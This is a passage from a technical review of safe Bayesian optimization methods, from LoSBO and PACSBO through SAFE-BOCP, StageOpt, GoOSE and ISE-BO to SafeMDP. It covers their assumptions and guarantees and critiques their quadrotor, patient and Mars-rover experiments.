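With noisier measurements, LoSBO would lose some of its advantage. A Gaussian process averages repeated readings, so its lower bound at an input rises towards the true value, but LoSBO uses each reading separately. With E = 2b, its lower bound at an input never exceeds the true value minus b, however often it repeats the trial. Normal noise has no largest error, so the user would have to set a limit that errors rarely exceed. With E at four standard deviations, the chance that any of 20 readings is too high by more than E is about 0.06%.

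LoSBO also loses the convergence guarantee, because SafeOpt's proof relies on how the model and the safe set interact. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they never came across such a function.

The main objection to LoSBO concerns the Lipschitz constant L. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. This is true, but the original SafeOpt already required L, so LoSBO removes one unknown number, the norm, and adds only the noise limit. People who use the popular version without a Lipschitz constant would also have to supply L, but it would replace the norm, which nobody knows how to derive, with a number that an engineer can sometimes obtain from physics.

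### Estimating the norm from data

Data alone can give only a lower bound on the norm, so an upper bound needs a further assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts with the posterior mean of the Gaussian process, which belongs to the RKHS and has a norm that can be computed exactly. In its simulations, this norm approached the true norm from below as the trials covered the range more densely.

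One method trains a small neural network to predict the unknown function's true norm from the norm of the Gaussian process mean and a measure of how densely the trials cover the range. The training data come from SafeOpt runs on artificial functions whose norms are known.

The program then checks the prediction against random functions that agree with the measurements, apart from noise. Each function is a sum of bumps. Some bumps are centered at the inputs already tried, with weights that make the function fit the data, and many others are centered at random places, with random weights. The prediction passes if it is at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. Otherwise the program draws more functions, and if the prediction still fails, the program multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

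For three example data sets from a function with norm 1, the smallest estimate that passed was 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate is far too cautious at first but gets closer to the true norm with more data.

The check is valid only if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. The user influences that average by choosing the number of bumps and the maximum size of their weights. A function that looks flat at every tried input and is very steep elsewhere would break the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem in *PACSBO* covers only the norm estimate. *PACSBO* leaves a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

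Tokmak and colleagues supplied that proof in 2025 with the scenario approach, which bounds an unseen random quantity by drawing many examples from the same distribution. Here the quantity is the norm of f, and the examples are the norms of 1,000 random functions. The program ranks them, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as the bound. For 99% confidence that the bound covers the true norm with 90% probability, it can discard slightly under 80. A neural network still makes an estimate, but this can only raise the bound.

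The estimated norm also limits how fast f can change, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate Lipschitz constant. With the settings in the experiments, the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. A user can ask for a higher probability, but this raises the norm bound and slows the search.

Both algorithms also estimate separate norms for smaller regions around the trials. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate why this helps with a system that multiplies its state by a fixed number at every step. If the number is 0.9999, the state shrinks towards zero, but if it is 1.0001, the state grows without limit. Performance therefore drops very steeply at the edge of stability. This drop makes the norm over the whole range large, even if the function changes slowly everywhere the algorithm will explore.

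In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the 2025 method underestimated the norm of two. It then tuned one to eight settings in each of six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander in wind, without a safety violation. SafeOpt often broke the limit when the guessed norm was small, and usually explored very little or stopped early when it was large. The 2025 method also tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright on a rotating arm, in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

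The test on 200 functions was fairly mild, because the team built them from random bumps, much as it built the random functions that produced the bound. The theorem treats the norm of f as one more draw from the same distribution as the random norms, and Tokmak and colleagues concede that this essentially makes the method Bayesian. Its guarantee is therefore an average over functions and no longer covers a function chosen by an adversary. The user doesn't have to specify B, but has to choose a kernel and a procedure for generating random functions, and that procedure determines which B the algorithm arrives at.

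### Sampling the noise and the function

The PACSBO team next applied the scenario approach to measurement errors. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, requires that a computer can simulate the noise instead of assuming that the noise is sub-Gaussian. This allows heavy-tailed errors and errors whose size depends on the input.

At each trial, the program draws simulated errors and takes the largest as the limit for the real one. If the user accepts a 10% chance that each real error exceeds its limit, and wants 99.9% confidence in all the limits, the program needs 71 simulated errors at the first trial and 158 at the hundredth, which take little compute to produce. The scaling factor is the norm of f plus a term that combines the limits from all trials so far. For ten trials with unit normal noise, that term is roughly two to three times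 as large as in the data-dependent formula, so the flexibility makes the search more cautious.

One step of the proof appears to have a gap. It limits the probability that an error exceeds its bound to 10% for each trial, then treats all the bounds as holding together with high probability. For twenty independent errors, the probability that they all stay within their bounds could be as low as 12%. The interval depends on the combined size of the errors, so it will often still hold when a single error is large, but the stated probability doesn't follow from the argument as printed.

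In a synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the input, the new algorithm stayed safe and a standard one did not. The comparison was uneven, because the standard algorithm used a noise level of 0.00001, while the actual noise had a scale of 0.1 at an input of 0.5. With uniform noise that both algorithms could handle, they performed about equally well. The new algorithm also tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm over 200 iterations without a violation. It still requires a known norm, which the team set to 1 in all experiments.

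In April 2026, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, dropped the norm altogether and sampled whole functions. The user chooses a set of building blocks and a probability distribution for their weights. To draw one function, the program

1. draws random weights and random measurement errors;
2. subtracts the errors from the actual measurements;
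3. changes the weights as little as possible until the function passes through the corrected measurements.

At each input, the highest and lowest values among many drawn functions form the upper and lower bounds. If f is a draw from the same distribution, the scenario approach gives the number of functions needed for these bounds to contain f with the chosen probability.

The building blocks can be step-shaped, which produces functions with sudden jumps that SafeOpt's usual kernels rule out. The team used the method to tune a real Furuta pendulum in 20 iterations, again without a violation.

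However, the number of random functions needed grows with the size of the grid. For bounds that hold with probability 90%, at 99% confidence, the basic formula requires about 2,300 functions for a grid of 100 inputs. For the 10,000 pairs of settings in the quadrotor experiment, it would require about 200,000 in every round. A second version of the theorem may give tighter bounds because it accounts for how many of the functions touch the edge of the band.

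The assumption is also strong, because a user who cannot name one number, B, must now describe how likely every possible function is. A distribution over building blocks may be easier to discuss with an engineer than an RKHS norm, since one can plot random functions drawn from it and ask whether they look realistic. But if the distribution makes sudden drops too rare, the bounds will be too narrow, and the user may never discover this from measurements in the safe region.

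### Accepting a limited number of violations

All the methods so far rule out dangerous functions in advance. Zhang and colleagues make no assumption about the safety function, but they no longer aim for zero violations. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a rate α that the user chooses. It builds on online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's prediction intervals according to how often the model has recently been wrong.

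The algorithm keeps a running score e_t. In the simplest case, where the safety measurements have no noise, it updates the score after each trial by

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,(v_t - a),$$

where v_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of the response, and a is an internal target rate slightly different from α. A higher score gives a larger scaling factor. If the score is 0.95, for example, the factor is 1.96, the number of standard deviations that covers 95% of a normal distribution. At a score of 1 or more the factor is infinite. The safe set then contains only the seeds, so the next trial is certain to be safe.

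This limits the score. It can rise only after an unsafe trial, which can happen only while the score is below 1, so it always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). The score also counts the violations, since after T trials it equals its starting value plus η times the number of violations minus ηaT. Putting the two together limits the violations to αT if the algorithm uses

$$a = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1 - e_1}{\eta}\right).$$

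The proof assumes nothing about the kernel, the norm or the slope, so the limit on violations holds even if the Gaussian process is completely wrong.

With 50 trials, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the internal target is about 0.28 and the run can contain at most 15 violations. A safe trial lowers the score by 0.55, and an unsafe one raises it by 1.45. If the first trial is unsafe, the algorithm returns to a seed for one trial and then continues with a factor of about 1.6.

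This method has two drawbacks. By the same arithmetic, ten safe trials in a row would bring the score down to about −5.5. Three violations in a row would still leave it below zero, where the factor is 0 and the algorithm certifies any input with an acceptable predicted value. A long safe period can therefore lead to a cluster of unsafe trials. The formula also requires a positive value of a, which means αT must be greater than 1, so a user who can tolerate at most one violation cannot use this guarantee.

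With noisy measurements, an unsafe trial may look safe, so the algorithm counts a trial as a violation unless the reading clears the limit by a margin. For 25 trials, normally distributed noise and a 10% chance of failure over the run, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations. To set the margin, the user must know how likely large errors are or have enough samples of the noise to estimate that likelihood.

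Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a synthetic problem in which both used a lengthscale three times too long. For much of the run, more than 30% of SafeOpt's trials so far had been unsafe, although it is meant to make none. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its target of 30% throughout and found a slightly better answer. When the kernel and norm bound were correct, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the maximum in 20 trials, while SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with up to 10% of its trials allowed to be unsafe. Allowing unsafe trials therefore gained very little when SafeOpt's assumptions were true, so SAFE-BOCP is mainly useful when they are in doubt.

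In the film test, where a rating below 4 counted as unsafe, SafeOpt with the guessed B = 3 made unsafe recommendations, while SAFE-BOCP kept the rate of unsafe recommendations within each chosen limit. On the simulated reactor, SafeOpt met its target only when the measurement noise was large, because more noise widens its confidence intervals and makes its choices more conservative.

The guarantee bounds the number of violations but not their severity, so a reading just below the limit counts the same as a destroyed machine. This is acceptable for film recommendations and perhaps for chemical experiments with limited consequences. The first violation may destroy a quadrotor, so a guarantee of at most 15 violations would be of little use there.

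### Safety compared with a treatment nobody received

Some safety limits are relative. For example, a new drug may be acceptable only if patients do no worse on it than they would have on the standard treatment. A patient who receives the new drug doesn't also receive the standard treatment, so no measurement can show directly whether the trial was safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, July 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to this case.

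They start with records of people who had the standard treatment. One part of the records trains a model to predict the outcome, and the rest shows how far the predictions tend to fall short. Adding a high percentile of these errors to a new prediction gives an upper estimate U of what the standard treatment would have achieved. The safety value of a trial is then

$$q = Y - U + \omega,$$

where Y is the observed outcome and ω is the loss that the user is willing to tolerate.

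Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 units, and the model predicts that the standard drug would have lowered it by 10. 99% of the model's past predictions fell short by no more than 6, so U is 10 + 6 = 16. With a tolerance of 5, q is 12 − 16 + 5 = 1, and the trial counts as safe. With a tolerance of 3, q is −1, and the trial counts as a violation even though the new drug probably worked better than the standard one. An inaccurate prediction model therefore makes the algorithm very conservative.

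U will sometimes be too low, so the algorithm aims for a slightly smaller violation rate than the user requested. Avery and colleagues tested it on the reactor simulation and the film ratings and report that it kept violations within the chosen rate. In their medical example, the permitted rate is 1%. SAFE-BOCP must be allowed more than one violation, so a trial at that rate would need more than 100 treatment decisions.

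The estimate also assumes that the old records are comparable with the new patients. If the records come from one hospital and the trial takes place at another with older patients, the method gives more weight to the records of older people. This weighting corrects for recorded differences, such as age. If the patients also differ in something nobody recorded, U may be too low more often than the calculation allows.

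### What each method still needs

Every method in the table needs at least one safe starting point and a measurement that reflects the harm.

| Method | What else the user must supply | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a factor of 2, 3 or 4 | Kernel and lengthscale | Nothing |
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Kernel, lengthscale, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, noise level | Every trial, with high probability |
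| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant, largest possible error | Every trial, with certainty |
| PACSBO | Kernel, lengthscale, noise level, recipe for random functions | The norm estimate only |
| Norm estimation of 2025 | The same as PACSBO | Every trial, with high probability, if f resembles the random functions |
| Scenario-based noise bounds | Kernel, lengthscale, norm, noise that a computer can simulate | Every trial, with high probability, if the gap in the proof can be closed |
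| Function-based bounds | Probability distributions for the function and the noise | The bounds in each round, if f follows the chosen distribution |
| SAFE-BOCP | Permitted rate of violations, and limits on large errors if measurements are noisy | The share of unsafe trials |
| SAFE-BOCP with counterfactual policies | Permitted rate, tolerated loss, comparable records of the standard treatment | The share of trials that do worse than the standard by more than the tolerated loss |

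## How was the method extended and tried on robots and patients?

As the quadrotor crash showed, a single score cannot always cover both performance and safety. In an example from Berkenkamp and colleagues, a robot's shortest path passes close to an obstacle. If shorter paths score higher, the most dangerous path scores best, and no threshold on the score will exclude it.

A well-chosen score can hide the problem for a while. In the first quadrotor flights, the score penalized steering effort as well as distance from the target, so very aggressive settings scored badly. The second controller's score left out steering effort and so lacked this protection against aggressive settings.

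### One model for several limits

Berkenkamp and colleagues responded with SafeOpt-MC, where MC stands for multiple constraints. It stacks the performance function f and the safety functions g_i into a single surrogate function with an extra index:

$$h(x, i) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } i = 0 \\ g_i(x) & \text{if } i = 1, \dots, q \end{cases}$$

In the extended method, the Gaussian process takes as input a setting and an index that identifies the function being measured. Each trial returns one measurement per function, so 30 flights that each measure one performance score and two safety values produce 90 data points.

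The main reason for stacking the functions is to simplify the proof. Since h is a single function with a single output, one norm bound B and one failure probability δ cover the performance and all the limits. SafeOpt's proof applies almost unchanged, except that the information gain has to count q + 1 measurements per trial. The user still has to supply B, which must now be large enough for the whole of h.

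The kernel can also describe how the functions are related:

$$k\big((x,i),(x',j)\big) = \delta_{ij}\, k_i(x,x') + k_s(x,x')$$

Here δ_ij is 1 if the two indices are equal and 0 otherwise, k_i belongs to one function alone, and all the functions share k_s. If both parts have a variance of 0.5, the performance and a safety value at the same setting have a correlation of 0.5, so measuring one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Without the shared part, the model is a separate Gaussian process for each function.

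A setting enters the safe set only if it passes the test for every limit, but the evidence for each limit can come from a different neighbour. One certified setting may show that a new setting keeps its distance from the obstacle, while another shows that it stays below the speed limit. A certified setting therefore counts as an expander if a good result there could allow an uncertified setting to pass the test for at least one limit.

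SafeOpt-MC next tries the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions. This choice depends on the units, because the interval for a tracking error is numerically a thousand times wider in millimetres than in metres. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or dividing each width by the typical size of that function's values.

### Carrying results over to a new situation

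The best settings may depend on something the algorithm cannot choose, such as the battery level, the weather or the task. SafeOpt-MC treats such a variable as a context z and multiplies the kernel for the settings by a kernel for the contexts:

$$k\big((x,i,z),(x',i',z')\big) = k_x\big((x,i),(x',i')\big)\, k_z(z,z')$$

The correlation between two results is then the product of the correlation from their settings and the correlation from their contexts, so it is high only if both are similar. For example, correlations of 0.9 from the settings and 0.85 from the contexts give about 0.77. To choose a trial, the algorithm holds the context at its current value and searches only over the settings.

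The safety guarantee now also assumes that whenever a context arises, the algorithm already knows at least one safe setting for it. Otherwise a sudden drop in battery level, for example, could leave it with no safe trial to run. The user can meet this assumption by supplying a safe setting for every context in advance, or by having the algorithm stop and ask an expert when it has none.

### The quadrotor flights

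Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 quadrotor, with the Matérn kernel described earlier. A laptop needed much less than a second to choose each trial, so the flights could follow one another without human intervention.

| Task | Settings tuned | Safety limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 m, linear controller | Position gain, velocity gain | Overall cost | 30 trials, none below the limit |
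| Move 1 m, nonlinear controller | Time constant, damping ratio | Tracking error | A crash ended the run |
| Move 1 m, nonlinear controller | Time constant, damping ratio | Tracking error; angular velocity up to 0.5 rad/s | No violation |
| Fly a circle of radius 1 m at 1 m/s | Time constant, damping ratio | Tracking error up to 0.2 m; angular velocity up to 0.5 rad/s | No violation |
| Fly the same circle at rising speed | Time constant, damping ratio | Same as for the slower circle | Safe up to 1.8 m/s |

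The overall cost limit was meant to exclude settings clearly worse than the starting pair. The printed formula seems to contain a sign error, because it gives the starting pair a score below the limit of 0. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the formula first.

In the run with both limits on the 1 m move, the algorithm chose larger damping ratios, which kept the angular velocity moderate and still allowed a slightly faster response. On the circle, the vehicle lagged behind its moving target with the starting settings, so it flew too small a circle. With the tuned settings, it followed the target much more closely. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvements as flight paths and don't give a percentage gain.

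For the last task, the team treated speed as a context with a lengthscale of 0.25. If the speed kernel was also Matérn, results for the same setting had a correlation of 0.85 at speeds 0.1 m/s apart, but only 0.03 between 1 and 1.8 m/s. They could therefore use the flights at 1 m/s to certify settings for a slightly faster circle, but not for the final speed. They raised the speed in steps, each time to the highest value for which the model had certified at least one setting. This guaranteed that the assumption about contexts held. As the speed rose, the best settings became gentler, and above 1.8 m/s the vehicle would have broken the tracking limit.

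As with the other hardware tests, four runs without a violation are too few to establish a low failure rate.

### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt-MC still uses one rule, choosing the point with the widest confidence interval, both to expand the safe set and to find the maximum. The rule is good at expanding the safe set but less good at finding the maximum, because it picks the most uncertain potential maximizer instead of the most promising one. It also compares uncertainty about performance with uncertainty about safety, even if one concerns a gripping force and the other a temperature.

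*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates the two jobs. In the first stage, its algorithm, StageOpt, tries only expanders, always choosing the one whose safety values are most uncertain. This stage ends when the expanders' intervals are narrow enough or after a fixed number of trials. In the second stage, StageOpt applies the ordinary GP-UCB rule inside the safe set. This is the SAFE-UCB rule that got stuck in the earlier example, but here the safe set has already been expanded.

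Splitting the search is useful in medicine because a clinic can use the first stage to ask the patient only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and measure its benefit later.

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a grid of 25 by 25 inputs. For each type of problem, they drew 30 combinations of performance and safety functions and ran each algorithm for 100 trials from 10 seeds. StageOpt moved to its second stage once the safe set had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. It expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner.

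In the simplest case, with one safety function, StageOpt's lead was no more than about 5%, because the plotted best values from trial 40 onwards lie roughly between 2.05 and 2.15. With three safety functions, they lie roughly between 1.0 and 1.3, so its lead could have been larger. The safety functions also had only a tenth of the performance function's amplitude, and the team designed StageOpt specifically for functions on different scales.

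The comparison also included the usual constrained method. To make it comparably safe over 100 trials, the team allowed it a failure probability of only 0.1% per trial. With this limit, it explored so cautiously that it missed the best input.

### Spinal cord stimulation in one patient

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose stimulation for one patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), aiming to improve the patient's grip. The earlier tests had used recorded data from rats. In each of 564 trials over 10 weeks, an implant with 32 electrodes delivered one pattern of stimulation. StageOpt chose the pattern, and the team searched exhaustively through a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each one.

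It is often easier to say which of two treatments worked better than to give each a score, so the team used a version of StageOpt that learns from comparisons. A standard way to model such feedback gives the probability that x₁ beats x₂ as

$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,f(x_2) - f(x_1)}}$$

If the two values differ by 1, the better pattern wins 73% of comparisons, and with a difference of 3 it wins 95%. Each comparison carries less information than a precise score, but the algorithm can recover the underlying function from many of them.

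StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern, according to the paper. The physicians were confident that it had reached the entire safe region after 300 to 400 trials. From about trial 400, a smoothed curve of the results was clearly above the physicians' own best choice.

The paper does not explain how the team measured safety, what number the algorithm received or who judged it. It only mentions pain and harm to the patient's rehabilitation as dangers and requires every pattern to stay above a threshold. The result "no unsafe pattern" is therefore hard to interpret. Even if every trial had carried the same independent risk, 564 trials without an unsafe pattern would only rule out a risk above about 0.5% per trial, with 95% confidence, and only for this patient.

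Practice could explain part of the algorithm's late advantage over the physicians. The patient practised gripping for ten weeks and may have become stronger for that reason alone. The plot shows the physicians' best choice as a flat line, which does not account for such improvement. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and response to stimulation do not improve over time. The study shows that a team can run the algorithm on a person for weeks and find useful patterns. Showing that it chooses better than physicians would require more patients and repeated tests of the physicians' choice alongside the algorithm's.

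### Expanding only towards a promising input

StageOpt spends its first stage learning the entire safe region, which is wasteful if the best input is close to the seed. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE, an add-on for any optimiser that does not account for safety. The optimiser proposes an input, and GoOSE allows the trial only if it has certified that input as safe. Otherwise, GoOSE runs trials at certified inputs that could show whether the proposed one is safe.

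GoOSE keeps two sets of inputs. The pessimistic set contains the inputs it has certified as safe using lower bounds. The optimistic set contains all the inputs it might still certify if the safety values equal their upper bounds minus a small accuracy margin ε. The optimiser may propose any input in the optimistic set. If later trials show that GoOSE cannot certify a proposed input even under these optimistic assumptions, it removes that input from the set and requests another.

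Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, with L = 1, a threshold of 0 and ε = 0.1. A trial at 4 has given the interval [1.2, 1.4], which also certifies 3 and 5 as safe. The interval is [0.3, 2.5] at 3 and [0.4, 2.4] at 5, and the optimiser proposes 7. StageOpt would try 3 next because its interval is wider, even though 3 is farther from 7. GoOSE looks for a certified input that could certify 7. It would try 5, because a value of 2.4 there would guarantee at least 0.4 at 7.

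If that trial gives an interval of [1.5, 1.9], GoOSE can certify 6 but not yet 7. It then tries 6, where an interval of [1.2, 1.6] guarantees at least 0.2 at 7. The optimiser can now try 7, and GoOSE has run no trials on the other side.

GoOSE has a worst-case limit on the number of safety trials similar to SafeOpt's, but it approaches that limit only if the optimiser's proposals force it to explore everything. How many trials it avoids therefore depends on how good those proposals are.

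Turchetta and colleagues compared the three algorithms on 40 random functions with one input variable and 10 with two, using GP-UCB as GoOSE's optimiser and a scaling factor of 3. GoOSE's average regret fell fastest, especially with two variables, where the safe set has a longer edge to explore. They show these results only as curves. On a different kind of task, in which an agent moves through a map, they report that GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples than an earlier safe method.

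The design of the optimisation test favoured GoOSE. Performance and safety were the same function, so every input near the safety limit also performed poorly, and the average regret counted every trial. An algorithm that explores the edge of the safe set is bound to do badly on that measure. The StageOpt paper tracked only the best value found so far, which does not penalise a poor trial if it leads to a better one later.

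### Measuring what a trial reveals about safety

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all favour trials where the function value is uncertain. This is only an indirect way to learn whether untried inputs are safe. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) measure directly how much information a trial would give about the safety of untried inputs.

Let p be the probability, under the Gaussian process, that an input z is unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

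$$H(z) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy is greatest, about 0.69, when p is one half, and it falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. In the first worked example, the nearby input had a 0.4% chance of being unsafe, which gives an entropy of about 0.03, and the distant input had a 42% chance, which gives about 0.68. A further trial can therefore reveal much more about the safety of the distant input than of the nearby one.

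The value of a trial at x is the amount by which it should reduce this entropy, averaged over the measurements y it might return:

$$I(x; z) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[ H(z \mid y \text{ measured at } x) \right]$$

Bottero and colleagues replace H with a close approximation that gives this average an exact formula. For each certified input x, their algorithm, ISE-BO, finds the largest possible reduction over all z. It also uses an existing rule, max-value entropy search, to calculate how much a trial at x should reveal about the best performance in the safe set. It then tries the input with the highest score on either measure.

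This removes the need for a list of expanders. The algorithm certifies inputs using the Gaussian process alone, without a Lipschitz constant, and can choose settings from a continuous range rather than a grid. However, it must search over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables. When there are many settings, the team restricts each search to a randomly chosen line. The convergence proof still assumes a finite set of inputs, and the safety guarantee still requires a bound on the norm.

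Measurement noise also affects the choice of trial. Suppose two certified inputs each have a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9 with an uncertified input whose predicted value is at the threshold. If the noise variance is 0.01 at one certified input and 1 at the other, the formula gives reductions of 0.36 and 0.05. SafeOpt's rule treats the two as equally good because their intervals have the same width.

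Bottero and colleagues found ISE-BO and SafeOpt about equally good over 100 trials on 50 random functions with two variables and the same noise level throughout. In tests with four and six variables, where one half of the range was much noisier than the other, ISE-BO found better inputs than SafeOpt-type methods, averaged over 30 runs. In another test, the route to the best input led through a region barely above the safety limit, and SafeOpt needed a well-chosen Lipschitz constant to get through it quickly. The two methods again performed about equally well on a simulated pendulum.

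The team also tested max-value entropy search restricted to certified inputs, with nothing to encourage expansion of the safe set. It performed about as well as SafeOpt and ISE-BO when performance and safety were the same function, but very poorly when they were independent. With a single function, the search for a higher value often leads to the edge of the safe set anyway. When the safety limits are separate, as on the quadrotor, inputs at the edge may not look promising for performance, so the algorithm needs a separate criterion for exploring there.

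The violation rates in the paper are 0.001 for both ISE-BO and SafeOpt and 0.379 for the unrestricted search. The table labels these as percentages, but they are probably fractions. A rate of 0.379% would mean fewer than one unsafe trial in every two runs, which seems too few for a method that can try anything. If the rates are fractions, the safe methods made about one unsafe trial in every ten runs.

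### Use on hardware by 2026

Ordinary Bayesian optimization was first used on robot hardware in 2007, to tune a robot's gait. According to Stenger and colleagues, the first quadrotor paper brought the safe version to control and robotics almost a decade later and became influential. Their review includes 110 hardware papers on Bayesian optimization of all kinds, so the total does not show how widely engineers use the safe version. Bottero and colleagues also cite safe methods for tuning a type of industrial controller and for personalising treatments in plasma medicine.

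Engineers still typically use the method to tune a few numbers in an existing controller. This keeps the number of trials low because they have already decided how the controller works and the algorithm only has to adjust it. The 2025 experiment on a real Furuta pendulum, described in the previous section, tackled a problem of the same size as the first quadrotor run ten years earlier. It had a better basis for safety, with an estimated norm bound and a proof in place of a guessed scaling factor.

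It is still hard to say which selection rule an engineer should use, because the papers on StageOpt, GoOSE and ISE-BO each used their own test functions and did not all measure success in the same way. Stenger and colleagues see the lack of standard test problems as a significant gap in controller tuning generally. They have published TuneControl, a small set of shared tuning tasks, and invited other researchers to add to it.

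## What changes when an action affects later choices?

SafeOpt assumes that every trial starts afresh. Each quadrotor flight began from almost the same place, so a poor but safe setting wasted five seconds and didn't restrict what the team could try next. A rover exploring Mars isn't reset between moves. It can drive into a crater without breaking any safety limit and then be unable to leave because every way out is too steep.

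The standard model for problems where an action affects later choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule that gives the next state (or its probabilities) from the current state and action alone, and a reward. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to processes with finitely many states and no randomness in how actions change the state.

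The SafeMDP algorithm needs a map of where each action leads, but nobody has to know in advance which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must be at or above the threshold h. A Gaussian process models r, under the same assumptions about norm and slope as in SafeOpt. SafeMDP tries to explore every state that the rover can safely visit, rather than search for the best one.

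### Safe, reachable and able to return

SafeMDP keeps a set Ŝ of states that the rover may visit. A new state has to pass three tests to join it:

1. It is safe, by SafeOpt's slope test from a state already in Ŝ.
2. The rover can reach it in one step from Ŝ.
3. The rover can get back to Ŝ from there, in any number of steps, through states that have passed the slope test.

If S_t contains the states that pass the slope test, the algorithm keeps those that also pass the other two tests:

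$$\hat S_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1}) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat S_{t-1}).$$

To find the last set, the algorithm starts with Ŝ_{t−1} and adds every state in S_t from which one action leads into the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add.

For example, suppose a rover explores a grid with cells A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. It can move both ways along each row and on a ramp between C and F. It can also drop down a ledge from A to D or from B to E, but cannot climb back up it. L is 1 per step and the threshold is 0. The rover has measured A and B, and their intervals are [0.8, 1.0] and [1.4, 1.6] respectively.

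| Cell | Guaranteed value | One step from A or B? | Way back through certified cells? | May the rover go there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 | Yes | Yes, to B | Yes |
| D | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | Yes, down the ledge | No | No |
| E | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 | Yes, down the ledge | No | No |
| F | 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 | No | Yes, through C | No |

E is certainly safe, so SafeOpt would accept it immediately, but SafeMDP rejects it because the only moves from E lead to D and F, and neither is certified safe.

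The rover therefore goes to C. Suppose its measurements raise the lower bound there to 1.5, which guarantees at least 0.5 at F. The rover now has a safe way back from E, along the bottom row to F and up the ramp, so SafeMDP accepts E and F in the same round, although the rover has never visited F. If the true value at C were only 0.9, no measurement there could show that F is safe, and E would stay off limits however safe it was.

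The rest of the loop is close to SafeOpt's, except that the algorithm selects only from expanders and sends the rover to the chosen one by the shortest safe path. Unlike GoOSE, it expands the safe set without needing a proposed goal.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, has explored everything it can safely reach. The theorem uses SafeOpt's original scaling factor, which is too large for practical use. It also adds a requirement that the rover be able to travel between any two states in the seed set without leaving the set. A seed set with only one state meets this requirement if the rover can stay put there.

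Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on real height data from Mars, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The Mars Science Laboratory rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees, a rise of about 0.47 metres per horizontal metre. The limit applied only to climbing, so the rover could drive down into a crater in one corner of the area.

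In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. The team also removed parts of the method one at a time:

- Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety test, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted a climb that was too steep.
- Without the preference for states that could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

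These results show clearly that the rover needs both safety and a way back. They are weaker evidence that SafeMDP would be safe on a real mission. The team fixed β at 2 instead of using the theorem's formula, so the guarantee did not cover these runs. They also had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and reasonable exploration on this terrain, but a rover on unknown ground would need those settings before it moved.

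### When nobody knows where an action leads

SafeMDP's map is often unavailable. A robot's designers may know exactly which positions are dangerous and still be unable to predict where a given motor command will take it. In the second half of the thesis, Berkenkamp therefore uses the Gaussian process to model the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state. If the engineers have a rough physical model p, the Gaussian process only has to learn its error g:

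$$s_{t+1} = p(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t).$$

The norm bound B now applies to g, and the confidence interval covers the next state instead of a safety value. The algorithm also needs a region from which a known controller can bring the system back. It may try an action only if every next state in the interval lies inside that region.

Ignoring speed for simplicity, suppose a controller can recover a pendulum from any lean of up to 0.30 radians. The model predicts that a strong push would produce a lean of 0.25, give or take 0.08. The pendulum might end up at 0.33, so the algorithm doesn't try that push. It can try a weaker push with a predicted lean of 0.20 and the same margin, because the lean would be at most 0.28. If the resulting data narrow the margin for the strong push to 0.04, the algorithm can try that push too.

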